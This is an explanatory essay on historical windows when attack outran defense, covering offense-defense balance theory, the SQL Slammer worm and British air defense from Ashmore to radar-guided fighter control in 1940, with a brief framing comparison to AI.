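# When attack outran defense for a time: bombers, internet worms, spam and the comparison with AI

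## What it means for attack to outrun defense

In war and in computer security, attack and defense seldom improve at the same pace. A new method of attack can work so well, and cost so little, that for some years defenders have no answer they can afford. Bombers seemed to have this advantage before radar. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves between computers over a network without human help, had it from the first large outbreak in 1988 into the early 2000s. Spam (unsolicited bulk email) had it until mail providers learned to filter it. Defenders later closed most of the gap in all three cases. Some people expect artificial intelligence to follow the same course, with a dangerous period before defenders eventually get ahead.

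One worm, SQL Slammer, shows that attackers can keep a lead even after a defense exists. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server. Microsoft (2002) announced the flaw in a bulletin dated 24 July 2002, rated it critical and offered a patch, which is a software update that removes a security flaw. The worm appeared on 25 January 2003, 185 days later. It infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, and the disruption reached airlines and cash machines. Every one of those machines would have been safe from it with the July patch. (The 90 percent is a share of the machines still open to attack, so nobody can work out from it how many owners had installed the patch in time.)

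### A ratio of costs

Scholars of international relations compare attack and defense using the offense-defense balance. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a country guards its border with forces that cost $100 million. If an invader must spend $300 million to break through, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the easier task. If a new weapon lets the invader break through for $50 million, the ratio falls to 0.5.

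The same balance can be expressed as the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. Before the new weapon, the defender needed about 33 cents to offset each of the invader's dollars; afterwards it needs two dollars. Who wins also depends on their budgets. At two dollars to one, a defender can still offset all of the attacker's spending if its budget is four times as large, but not if the budgets are equal.

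The arithmetic assumes that each further dollar buys as much as the last. This is doubtful, because in the model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe), growing investment favors offense first and defense later. The arithmetic also assumes that people agree on what to count as a cost. *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (Hammes 2021) cites former cyber operators and other scholars on this point. Breaking into one more network may be cheap for an attacker who already has the tools and infrastructure, but building and maintaining them takes expensive research, engineering and training. Attackers are far ahead if an analyst counts only the last break-in, but they may not be if the analyst counts the whole program.

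### Levy's objection, and a measure for each case

The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the idea of an offense-defense balance was too vague for historical analysis, because writers used the same phrase for several different things. Later work gives his objection considerable support. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) counts geography, alliances and the popularity of governments as part of the balance, along with weapons. For the military part alone, it offers three possible measures, which need not move together: the chance that an attacking force beats a defending force of equal cost, the relative cost of offsetting the other side's improvements, and the ratio of losses when forces of equal cost meet.

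Van Evera holds that thermonuclear weapons gave the defense an overwhelming advantage after 1945, while Hammes holds that the offense has generally dominated in conventional conflicts since the Second World War. Both can be right, because Van Evera is asking whether one great power could conquer another and Hammes is asking who has the upper hand on the battlefield, but a reader who wants to know "the balance" in 1970 will find two opposite answers. Van Evera also uses "offense-dominant" in a relative sense. He thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he applies the term to periods when attack is merely easier than usual. According to the Cato Institute, most scholars of cyber security seem unaware of this confusion in the older literature.

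One solution is to break the balance into parts. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda judge the value of drones to Taiwan by four indicators they derive from Glaser and Kaufmann, only one of which is cost. A history of a single kind of attack can more simply use one narrow measure throughout.

For bombers, that measure is the interception rate, the share of attacking aircraft or raids that defending fighters meet. A fighter that meets a bomber may still fail to shoot it down, so the rate is an upper limit on the fighters' success and a poor guide to how close they came to that limit.

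For worms, the natural measure is the number of infected hosts (computers on the network), together with the doubling time, which is how long that number takes to double early in an outbreak. Email worms have to be counted separately because they spread only as fast as people open them. The counts are less precise than they look. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 distinct addresses infected by Slammer but treated the figure as a lower bound, because a mistake in the worm's random number generator hid some infected machines from their monitors.

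The amount of spam that reaches inboxes matters more than the amount sent, which can grow even while inboxes get cleaner. One must also count false positives, the harmless items that a defense wrongly treats as attacks, because otherwise a filter that threw away all mail would score perfectly. Network defenses can also block harmless traffic. Administrators could block Slammer's traffic because little else of importance used the same port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic). Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used the port that carries web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

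Each of these measures counts attacks that get through or fail to, rather than comparing the costs of attack and defense. A change in the count suggests a change in the cost ratio only if neither side's spending jumped at the same time. This weakness is worst in wartime, when both sides spend all they can. But the counts have units, and historians who disagree about them can check the evidence.

### When a window opens and when it closes

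A window of offense dominance, or window for short, is a limited period in which attackers succeed and defenders cannot yet stop them at a comparable cost. A window opens when attacks begin to succeed reliably, so a single surprise attack is not enough. Hammes distinguishes offense dominance, an advantage the attacker can use throughout a conflict, from the temporary gain of choosing the time and place of the first blow. That gain often runs out before the attacker reaches any strategic goal.

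The closing date is harder to define, but the most useful definition is the date when a working defense covers most targets. The coverage lag is the time between the first working defense and that date. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) modeled how a computer system moves between hardened, vulnerable and compromised states, and found in three case studies that systems often stay vulnerable long after a fix is available.

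The flaw that Slammer exploited helps explain why. Other companies had built Microsoft's database engine into their own products, so an organization could own a vulnerable machine without having bought SQL Server. A vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, *Microsoft SQL Server 2000 contains stack buffer overflow* (2002), lists dozens of companies that had done this or may have. One of them, BindView, says it gave customers a tool for finding vulnerable systems about a day after the July announcement. Microsoft was notified in May 2002, but every other company whose notification date appears in the note heard from the center only after the worm had struck.

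Other rules would put the closing date at very different times. If a window closes with the first working defense, the age of worms would have ended in the week it began, fourteen years before Slammer, because programmers circulated fixes for the holes that the Morris worm used within days of its release in November 1988. By the same rule, the window for the flaw that Slammer used closed six months before anyone exploited it.

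Radar shows a similar spread of dates. British researchers demonstrated in 1935 that radio waves could detect an aircraft. Radar-based defense had its first large success in the daylight battles of 1940, but through the following winter German bombers still reached British cities by night with small losses. A historian could date the end of the bomber's advantage to 1935, 1940 or some time after the winter of 1940–41, depending on whether the test is proof that the method works, a first big victory, or protection for most targets at most hours.

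The choice of rule for the closing date matters because it changes the accumulated harm, the total damage done between the opening and closing dates. If attackers do $2 billion of damage a year, and three rules put the closing date one, six and eight years after the opening, the totals are $2 billion, $12 billion and $16 billion for the same history. Real damage does not arrive at a steady rate, and it depends on what attackers want as well as what they can do. Slammer, for example, carried no destructive payload, and its harm came from clogged networks and stalled database servers. The "most targets" rule also requires that somebody counted the targets, and often nobody did. In those cases, a range of dates reflects the uncertainty better than a single year.

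### Advantages that people only believed in

Van Evera treats a real advantage for attackers and the belief in one as separate causes of war, which do not always occur together. Leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that attack is easy have reason to strike first, keep their plans secret, build larger armies and bargain harder. Van Evera's main example is Europe between 1890 and 1918, when elites believed conquest was very easy although rapid-firing small arms, barbed wire, trenches and railroads had made it very hard. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre called for a larger standing army, arguing that reservists needed three to four weeks to mobilize and would arrive after the outcome was settled. The war that began the next year lasted more than four years.

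Van Evera concludes that the perceived balance affects the risk of war even more than the actual one, but the European evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests because it depends on a single period. The article divides the continent's history from before 1792 to the 1990s into eight periods and scores each for the actual balance, the perceived balance and the amount of war, using an index that Van Evera describes as "author's estimates". The overall scores for the actual and perceived balance differ only in 1890–1918, which did see a great deal of war despite a strong defense, as the theory predicts.

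The more modest claim that beliefs about the balance drive decisions is much easier to accept. Those beliefs can be wrong in either direction, since people can miss a real period of offensive advantage or imagine one. According to Van Evera, German leaders in the late 1930s recognized what armored forces could do on the attack, while the elites of the other great powers thought defense was dominant. A false belief that offense is strong may also help make itself true, because states that hold it buy more offensive forces with money that could have gone to defense. Of the three cases, bombers need the most care here, because governments spent years planning around the expected effects of air raids before they had seen a large campaign.

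### Why these three cases

In each of the three cases, people at the time noticed the attacker's lead, a defense later worked, and both are reasonably well documented. The cases differ in what gave the attacker the advantage. A bomber could reach its target before defenders had found it and climbed to meet it. A worm needed no further human effort once its author had released it, and a spammer paid almost nothing for each additional message. If all three follow the same pattern, it is less likely to be explained by the peculiarities of one technology.

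In all three cases, attack's lead over defense ended. That makes them worth studying, but no number of such cases can show that these leads always end. Studying only leads that have ended also tends to understate how long they last, because the longest ones are the most likely to be still going and so left out. In Hammes's reading of military history, offense dominated conventional ground combat from the last year of the First World War until recent years, when new sensors and drones began to shift the balance back toward defense. Anyone collecting examples of ended leads during that century would have had to leave this one out.

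## Why bombers were hard to stop before radar

On 13 June 1917 German Gotha bombers killed 162 people in a daylight raid on London, and within seven weeks the War Cabinet had put all of London's air defenses under one officer, Major General E. B. Ashmore. He placed a belt of guns 25 miles east of the city, with a zone for fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines between ground observers and his operations center. The defenses turned back two raids that August. The Germans switched to night attacks, which they gave up after losing six Gothas on 19 May 1918. *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, Alexander's history of British fighter defense, considers Ashmore's arrangement the model for air defense ever since. But the defenses accounted for only about one in twenty of the enemy aircraft that came within their reach, according to Collier's *Retrenchment and Air Defence* (1957), part of the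 British official war history.

Britain then dismantled nearly all its air defenses. By the end of 1920, no guns or searchlights protected London. When the government decided to rebuild, its planners went back to Ashmore's layout, but that layout depended on bombers being slow, and they were getting faster.

### The race to get fighters into position

To intercept a raid, the defenders had to detect it, estimate its course, pass the report to an airfield, get fighters up to the bombers' height and then find the bombers, which had kept flying the whole time.

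The 1923 plan put an "Aircraft Fighting Zone" 15 miles deep around London. An enlarged version that followed began the zone 35 miles inland. Alexander explains that the gap had to be that wide to give fighters on the ground time to take off and climb to 14,000 feet, the height of the attacking bombers. A Sopwith Snipe of 1918 needed more than ten minutes to reach 10,000 feet, while a Hawker Fury of 1931 reached 20,000 feet in under eight. At those average rates, the Snipe would take more than 14 minutes to reach 14,000 feet and the Fury less than six.

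Bomber speed doubled between 1918 and the early 1930s, as Collier notes in his next chapter, *Disarmament and Rearmament*. The table uses round figures of 90 miles an hour for 1918, 180 for the early 1930s, and 250 for later bombers.

| Bomber speed | Time to fly the 35 miles from coast to zone | Time left after a Snipe's climb | Time left after a Fury's climb | Time to cross the 15-mile zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
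| 90 mph | 23 min | 9 min | 18 min | 10 min |
| 180 mph | 12 min | none | 6 min | 5 min |
| 250 mph | 8 min | none | 3 min | under 4 min |

The defenders had only the time left over from the climb to spot the raid, work out where it was going, telephone the airfield and get the pilots into the air. A Fury could still intercept bombers flying at 180 miles an hour if there were no delays. But only three of the 17 planned fighter squadrons were to have such fast interceptors, and the plan stationed them near the coast, where they lost the benefit of the 35-mile gap. The others flew "zone fighters", which also had to work at night and so needed a low landing speed and a heavy radio. These were slower than the RAF's own single-engine day bombers, so a zone fighter that arrived behind a raid by bombers that fast could not catch up.

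Reports also became outdated quickly. At 180 miles an hour a bomber covers three miles a minute, so a position four minutes old is wrong by 12 miles, and the raid may have turned since. The Observer Corps, the civilians who reported aircraft from the ground, had only four of the 18 groups it needed in 1928, and cloud could hide aircraft from even a complete network. Collier writes that in 1918 Ashmore could order fighters up as raiders crossed the coast and have some hope of meeting them before they reached their target. By the early 1930s the order had to go out while the raiders were still some miles out to sea, where no observer on land could see them.

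### Concrete ears and standing patrols

The most promising way to detect aircraft over the sea was to listen for them. British engineers built acoustic mirrors, large curved concrete walls that concentrated the sound of distant engines, including one 200 feet long at Hythe in Kent. Sound takes about five seconds to travel a mile, so the noise of a bomber 15 miles out would take about 75 seconds to reach a mirror. If the mirror picked it up, the defenders would have nearly nine minutes of warning for a bomber flying at 90 miles an hour, but less than four for one flying at 180.

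Collier calls the experiments at Hythe disappointing, and Alexander writes that the mirrors had only limited success in the 1933 air exercise. Judkins writes in *Sound and fury*, a study of early British air defense, that faster bombers had made the effort futile by 1935 and that the program stopped. Researchers had also considered detecting aircraft by the heat of their engines or the electrical effects of their ignition systems, but all these methods had serious defects.

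Without early warning, the remaining option was to keep fighters in the air all day. *Some Lessons of the Air Exercises 1930*, by an officer on the staff of one of the two sides, describes how that side tried this with its three fighter squadrons, which flew continuous patrols over a short line between two airfields. They made more than fifty interceptions, most of them with the advantage of numbers. The officer still called the method "uneconomical". It put a heavy strain on the squadrons, and lengthening the line at all would have immediately reduced the number of interceptions.

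If one short line takes three squadrons, the 17 squadrons planned for home defense could have guarded five such lines, but the fighting zone eventually stretched from Cambridgeshire to Bristol. The attacker could also choose when to come, so patrols had to fly whether or not there was a raid. An attacker could therefore make the defender spend heavily just by owning bombers. Collier judges that the patrols would have worn the fighter force "to a standstill".

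### Douhet, Trenchard and Baldwin

Long before this, some airmen had concluded that defense was nearly pointless. The Italian general Giulio Douhet expected fleets of bombers to fly over armies and navies, destroy the enemy's cities and industry, and so force a surrender. He claimed that no defense against aircraft was possible (Carter 1998, *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive*). Carter, a US Air Force officer, makes the weaker claim that defenders in the air lack the advantages of position and time that help defenders on land.

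Hugh Trenchard, head of the RAF for most of the 1920s, held a milder version of Douhet's view. He thought planners should first decide how many aircraft they needed for attack and give the defense whatever was left. Trenchard compared bombing to football, in which a side that only guards its goal cannot win, and he expected the French to "squeal before we did" if the two countries bombed each other. (France was the yardstick because it had the strongest air force within range. Hardly anyone in London thought war with it likely.)

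In practice the RAF was less single-minded about bombers. Trenchard opened the planning meetings of July 1923 by proposing 39 bomber and 13 fighter squadrons. His senior officers argued for more fighters, and he settled on 35 bomber and 17 fighter squadrons. Half of the first 18 squadrons the RAF then formed were fighter squadrons. Carter asks whether air forces have fallen into a "cult of the offensive", a faith in attack so strong that they ignore the evidence, and the RAF of 1918–38 is one of his cases. Alexander's account of the 1923 meetings is evidence against the stronger forms of that charge.

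Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the cabinet as Lord President of the Council, made the best-known statement of the bomber's advantage on 10 November 1932, at the end of a House of Commons debate on disarmament. He said the man in the street should realize that there was "no power on earth that can protect him from being bombed", and that "the bomber will always get through" (Baldwin, 1932, *The Air Threat*). One of his reasons was that there was too much sky to guard.

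Baldwin wanted his speech to give new energy to the disarmament talks at Geneva. One press comment from the period, reproduced in Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019), argued instead that Britain needed an air force able to retaliate so heavily that no enemy would find an attack worthwhile. In March 1933, Winston Churchill complained that the speech had caused alarm without offering a solution, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Discussion in the House of Commons*.

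Historians disagree about whether Baldwin was right. Collier thinks he "had reason on his side", since nobody in 1932 knew how to get the necessary warning. Alexander calls the remark disingenuous because fighters had done well in exercises, and thinks it more accurate to say that *some* bombers would always get through. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane drew a similar distinction about gas masks in *ARP* (1938). He wrote that no mask gives complete protection against phosgene, but a good one would save its wearer at a concentration that kills an unprotected person in a single breath.

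### How officials forecast the dead

The official casualty forecasts multiplied the casualties expected per ton of bombs by the tonnage the enemy might drop. *The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), part of the official history of wartime social policy, traces both figures.

Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, including 1,413 deaths, or 16 casualties per ton. The rate was higher in crowded London, at 52 per ton for the 16 night raids of 1917–18 and 121 per ton for two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's planning body, settled on an estimate of 50 casualties per ton for densely populated areas, with one-third killed and two-thirds wounded.

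That figure rested on weak evidence. In the next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss shows that it came from 1,088 casualties and an estimate of 21 tons of bombs. Another official history put the weight at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the ratio to about 44 casualties per ton. The casualties also included 130 people hit by anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush for a shelter. Also excluding them lowers the ratio to about 38. Two raids had caused more than 40 percent of the total casualties. It was also wrong to assume a constant ratio, because people would leave a city under heavy attack and each further ton would cause fewer casualties. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number had come from, but they kept using it.

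Meanwhile the expected tonnage of bombs grew. In 1922 the former prime minister Arthur Balfour warned of 75 tons a day on London. The Air Staff estimated that a German attack would deliver 150 tons a day in its 1934 forecast and 644 in its 1937 forecast. For the 1937 figure it assumed that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by the spring of 1939, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. It took off a third for attacks on France, then more than half of the remaining 1,500 tons for British defenses, bad weather, accidents and other losses, so the forecast did not assume that every bomber would get through. The Air Staff also thought that the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

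In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, the British government's main forum for military planning, assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. This total of 1.8 million casualties matches about 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days, at 50 casualties per ton. The Ministry of Health later estimated that it might need 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds. In 1938 a group of leading psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

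Officials first used the worst of the newer evidence from the Spanish Civil War. Reports from Barcelona in March 1938 gave 3,000 casualties from 42 tons of bombs, so the Home Office's air raid department raised its ratio to 72 casualties per ton. About the middle of 1939, the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war, which showed that 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties per ton, including 3.5 deaths. At those rates, the 60-day attack would have killed about 126,000 people rather than 600,000. Titmuss could not establish whether all the ministries concerned ever saw the new figures.

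Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) calculates that, under the most pessimistic official assumptions combined, bombing would kill or seriously wound more than two million people within two months. That is about ten times the number it killed or seriously wounded in Britain during the entire war.

### How large the lead really was

The forecasts were about the damage bombs would do, but the RAF also had evidence from exercises on whether fighters could intercept the bombers first. Alexander reports that the defenders intercepted half of the raids in 1927. In 1928 they intercepted 84 percent of daytime raids, missing only nine of 57. In 1931 fighters that waited on the ground until controllers sent them up intercepted 83 percent of the daylight raids on London and 46 percent of the night raids.

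These rates suggest that defense was not hopeless, but the earlier ones probably overstate how well the defenders could do. The staff officer who described the 1930 exercises wrote that in all previous large exercises the attackers had kept to a timetable fixed in advance. In 1930 both commanders were free to plan as they liked for the first time, and three squadrons that waited on the ground for warnings made almost no interceptions. That result understates what the defense could do, because the defending side had very few telephones, its observation posts worked badly, and it had sent most of its fighters to attack enemy airfields. The 1931 exercise is the best guide to what the system could do at that date, although it did not test the system against the faster bombers that followed.

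Even if fighters had intercepted most of the bombers, most would still have got through. If fighters met 83 percent of the bombers and shot down a tenth of those, about 92 percent of the bombers would survive each raid, so Baldwin's sentence would hold on any given night. But after ten such raids the attacker would have lost more than half of its force. A government preparing for a long campaign would care about those cumulative losses, while one worried about a single overwhelming blow would care about how many bombers survived each raid.

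Accuracy was another weak point in the case for the bomber. By 1939 the Air Ministry assumed that 27 aircraft flying at 20,000 feet could put 40 tons of bombs into a square with quarter-mile sides. In 1941 the Butt Report, a British study of the bombing of Germany, found that only one in five of the bombers sent out came within five miles of the target. According to an article published by the RAF Museum, the report had many flaws, among them its reliance on 650 photographs from 100 raids. Even so, the gap between a quarter of a mile and five miles is too wide for sampling problems to explain.

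The wars in Spain and China showed that bombers could reach cities and kill many people. In a Commons debate of June 1938, quoted in Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — III*, one member cited 378 dead at Alicante and 500 casualties in the small town of Granollers, and an earlier speaker mentioned an appeal from the mayor of Canton. There was less evidence of the predicted collapse in morale. A professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health in May 1939 that acute mental illness had not markedly increased there during the war. Collier records that German commanders came away from Spain more inclined to use their air force to clear the way for an advancing army and less interested in bombing cities to win a war outright.

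The evidence suggests that bombers had an advantage over the defense, but a smaller one than people believed. At night and in cloud, the advantage was clear throughout. By day it was small in 1931, but it grew over the next few years as bombers became faster and the warning system did not improve. By 1933 the commander of Britain's air defenses, Robert Brooke-Popham, was reporting that the Observer Corps could no longer give enough warning of fast day bombers. The next year he and his colleagues concluded that the fighting zone should be deeper, and in January 1935 his committee recommended 20 miles. At 180 miles an hour, the extra five miles gave the fighters another 100 seconds.

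### What the fear did to policy

Fear of the bomber first pushed Britain toward disarmament. Hansard (1932), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in July 1932 the government proposed a complete ban on bombing from the air, except within limits to be agreed. The disarmament talks failed partly because an aggressor could drop bombs from civil aircraft. Britain held back from rearming while the talks lasted, which helped to delay the fighter and bomber squadrons planned in 1923 that were already behind schedule.

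After Germany left the talks in 1933, the same fear encouraged rearmament instead. Neville Chamberlain, who controlled the budget as chancellor, persuaded the cabinet in 1934 to halve the army's share of a proposed rearmament program and, by Alexander's account, nearly double the RAF's. The new plan raised the number of front-line bombers at home from 394 to 500 and the number of fighters from 204 to 336. Fighters grew much faster in proportion, though official doctrine still favored bombers. Kirby and Capey, in *The air defence of Great Britain, 1920–1940*, note that the RAF's scientific work after 1935 also concentrated on interception and neglected the striking power of its bombers.

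Civil planners prepared for panic as well as injuries. London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 regular troops to control the crowds leaving the city, and in April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities. Alexander quotes one historian's view that belief in the German air force's power was probably the most important single cause of appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Hitler. This is hard to prove because the government also had economic and military reasons to avoid war. Alexander's own criticism is that spending on the air force left Britain with an army too small to help save France in 1940.

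Historians broadly agree that the British overestimated what bombing would do to them, but they still disagree about whether the RAF neglected its fighters. A. J. P. Taylor thought it had, and the political scientist Barry Posen argues that civilian politicians forced a defensive strategy on reluctant airmen. Stephen Rosen and John Ferris see steady work on air defense from 1923 onward, and Ferris calls the Battle of Britain a walk-over. Alexander, an RAF officer writing in an RAF journal, largely agrees with them. The interception rates support their view for the years up to 1931, but good organization could not make up for how little warning the fighters had.

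In March 1936 a member of parliament asked Baldwin, who was prime minister again, whether anything had happened since 1932 to change his opinion about the bomber. Baldwin replied that there had been "valuable progress" and that it would not be in the public interest to say what it was, according to Hansard's *Air Defence*.

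## How radar and fighter control ended the bomber's advantage by day

The progress that Baldwin would not describe in March 1936 almost certainly included radar, which locates an aircraft by the radio waves that bounce off it. Late in 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, had complained that the air-raid warning system was primitive, and the ministry set up a committee to ask whether recent science could improve it. Henry Tizard, the rector of Imperial College in London, chaired the committee, which became known as the Tizard Committee. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), Wimperis soon talked with Robert Watson-Watt, who studied the upper atmosphere by radio at the National Physical Laboratory.

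Watson-Watt proposed sending short radio pulses and timing their echoes, and his assistant Arnold Wilkins did the calculations. According to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*, officials at once proposed a £10,000 grant, on condition that a demonstration succeeded. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, and Wilkins's receiver picked up reflections from as far as eight miles away. The test showed that an aircraft reflects enough radio energy to detect, but it could not measure the bomber's distance because the transmitter's signal was continuous.

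In May 1935 a small team moved to a disused airfield at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, with £12,300 for its first year. By the end of July the team could detect known aircraft at up to 39 miles and unknown ones at up to 33. The first full radar station, at nearby Bawdsey, was working by August 1936, according to the museum trust Purbeck Radar. Five stations in southeast England took part in the air exercises of August 1938, and the RAF put them on continuous watch that September, during the Munich crisis. Officials then set 1 April 1939 as the deadline for finishing the chain of stations, according to Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*.

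The five stations of September 1938 are the best candidate for the first working defense, because the earlier team at Orfordness could detect a bomber but could not send fighters to meet it. Against bombers flying from Germany itself, the coverage lag was only about seven months, if the builders met their deadline. But in the summer of 1940 Germany took the French coast, and its aircraft could then reach parts of Britain that the planners had not expected to defend first. Hugh Dowding, the head of the RAF's Fighter Command, records in his official dispatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), that in January 1940 the continuous defenses stopped at Tangmere in Sussex. He asked for an extension in early February and learned of its approval on 8 May, two days before Germany attacked in the west. The defenses of the south and west were still "very incomplete" when the raids began. If the lag ends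 with the daylight victories of September 1940, it lasted two years. Those victories came five and a half years after the Daventry experiment.

### How an echo gives a position

The RAF's main radar stations, called Chain Home, each sent out 25 pulses a second and displayed the echoes as spikes along a horizontal line on a small screen. Radio waves travel about 186,000 miles a second, so an echo from an aircraft 80 miles away returns after about 860 millionths of a second. The spike's position along the line showed this delay and so gave the aircraft's range, usually to within a mile.

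Direction was much less exact. The operator compared the strength of the echo in two sets of fixed aerials at right angles to each other, turning a dial until the spike disappeared. The bearing on the dial could be wrong by up to 12 degrees, enough to misplace an aircraft 50 miles away by more than ten miles. Scientists at Bawdsey found it better to rely on the ranges from two stations.

Suppose two stations stand 30 miles apart on a straight coast, and the first measures a range of 50 miles to a raid while the second measures 40. Circles drawn around the stations at those ranges cross at two points. One is 40 miles out to sea, directly opposite the second station. The other is 40 miles inland, which Chain Home did not cover, so the raid must be at the point out to sea. If the 50-mile range is wrong by a mile, the calculated position shifts by less than two miles.

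Operators estimated height from the angle at which the echo arrived, which they found by comparing the echo in aerials mounted at different heights. At 50 miles, a one-degree error in that angle changes the height by about 4,600 feet. Cox, in *No 11 Group Instructions to Controllers and Analysis*, judges height estimation the greatest weakness of Chain Home. (Cox introduces the orders that Keith Park, the fighter commander in southeast England, sent to his controllers in 1940.) Operators also had to guess a raid's size from the shape and flicker of its spike, and a large formation, or several flying close together, could produce a single broad echo.

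Dowding gives the average range as about 80 miles and says the stations could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet. In 1939 the RAF began adding smaller stations, Chain Home Low, which swept a narrow beam around like a searchlight but could not measure height accurately. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* gives their range for an aircraft at 500 feet as up to 110 miles. Dowding's figure of about 30 miles is more believable as a normal range, because the curve of the earth ordinarily hides an aircraft at that height from a 200-foot tower beyond about 50 miles.

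Both kinds of radar station faced the sea. Once a raid had crossed the coast, only the Observer Corps could follow it. Observers used their eyes and binoculars in clear weather, and listened for aircraft flying above cloud. The RAF's *Battle of Britain* reports 30,000 observers at a thousand posts.

### One raid through the system

*Understanding the Dowding System*, by RAFFCA, an association of fighter controllers, lists three things a commander needs in battle: a picture of what is happening, the position of his own forces and a way to give them orders. Radar supplied part of the picture. The RAF relied on telephones, radio direction finding and staff in several rooms for everything else.

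When German bombers gathered over the Pas de Calais in September 1940, an operator on the Kent coast read the range and bearing of the echo and telephoned them to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory, north of London. Neighboring stations reported the same aircraft at slightly different positions. The filter room staff decided which reports belonged together, corrected them and produced one track, which they telephoned to the operations rooms, where plotters moved counters across a large map. By Cox's account, a reading took about four minutes to reach the map. A Heinkel 111, which cruised at 214 miles an hour according to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*, would have moved about 14 miles in that time.

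Park's controller at Uxbridge chose which squadrons to send and gave the order to the sector stations, each of which ran a few airfields. A sector controller then steered the fighters by radio. He knew where they were because a device called Pipsqueak made a fighter's radio transmit automatically for 15 seconds in every minute, and ground stations took bearings on the signal. As the raid came inland, observers' reports replaced the radar plots. The sector controller steered the fighters until the formation leader saw the enemy.

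Park found that the leaders then stopped telling anyone what they saw. On 26 August he ordered them to report the enemy's numbers, height, course and position as soon as they sighted a raid, because other squadrons were missing it in cloud or following inaccurate plots based on sound.

Some of this network was older than radar. In the 1920s, as Alexander describes, the air defense headquarters collected reports from coastguards, warships and observers and sent them out over a dedicated Post Office telephone circuit. The filter room was new. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* recounts that Watson-Watt formed a group at Bawdsey in 1937 to work on reporting, which he treated as part of the defense. The group soon replaced an unreliable machine for passing on the readings with telephones. It also compared operators, and found that RAF staff who had practiced for two or three hours a day over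 six months read the screen better than the scientists who had developed the equipment. The filter room moved to Bentley Priory and took control there on 8 November 1938.

### The time budget with radar

Before radar, the defenders' warning began when observers saw a raid at the coast. With radar on the coast of Kent, Park had about 20 minutes' warning of a raid building up over France. Filtering and telling took four minutes, which left 16. In October 1940 he sent his controllers the climbing times of a good average squadron: 13 minutes to 20,000 feet for the Spitfire and 16 for the Hurricane, the RAF's other main fighter. A pair of squadrons climbing together took 10 to 12 percent longer, and a wing of three took 15 to 18 percent longer. The table subtracts these climbing times from the 16 minutes. "Late" means that the fighters reach their height after the warning has run out.

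| Fighter and height | One squadron | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitfire, 20,000 feet | 3 min to spare | 1½ min to spare | 1 min to spare |
| Hurricane, 20,000 feet | nothing to spare | 2 min late | 2–3 min late |
| Spitfire, 25,000 feet | 2 min late | 4 min late | 5 min late |
| Hurricane, 25,000 feet | 5 min late | 7 min late | 8–9 min late |

These figures leave out the time squadrons took to find each other, which Park put at five to fifteen minutes for a wing of three. The figures explain why he usually sent squadrons in pairs, even though the Germans came in hundreds, and why he tried to send Hurricanes against the bombers and Spitfires against the escorts above. German bombers rarely flew higher than 16,000 feet by day, and a Hurricane squadron climbing at its average rate could reach that height in about 13 minutes.

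The old Fury biplane could reach 20,000 feet sooner than a Spitfire squadron, although the comparison is uneven because Park was giving times for a whole squadron climbing in formation, ready to fight. Fighter Command gained its extra minutes from earlier warning rather than faster climbing.

The margin was small enough for the Germans to remove it. In October they sent fighters in high, fast formations, some carrying bombs, which sometimes hit southeast London 17 minutes after the first radar plot. Park formed a special flight of Spitfires to take off at the first sign of activity, shadow the enemy and radio back their height. In ten days the Germans attacked the flight's aircraft seven times and shot down four pilots. Park also returned to standing patrols, an exhausting method that radar was supposed to make unnecessary. The RAF's *Report of Air Fighting in No 11 Group Area, November 1940*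 says he still needed them in suitable weather, although radar warning had improved substantially.

### The Biggin Hill experiments

In July 1936, before the chain of radar stations existed, Tizard asked the RAF to find out what fighters could do with the warning that radar might give. He wanted to know how long they would take to intercept a bomber if they received its approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. The trials began that August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent.

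Officers in the operations room plotted the bombers and the fighters and radioed a course to the fighters. The best-known method of choosing the course, which RAF staff named after Tizard, used a triangle with two equal sides. The controller drew a line from the fighter to the bomber and measured the angle between that line and the bomber's track. He then sent the fighter off at the same angle from its own end of the line. If the aircraft were 30 miles apart and the angle was 40 degrees, each would fly about 20 miles to the meeting point, which at 180 miles an hour takes six and a half minutes. A faster fighter would get there early. If the bomber turned, the controller measured a new angle. Some of the staff wanted an automatic calculator, but at first the officers decided that an experienced controller judging by eye did the job best.

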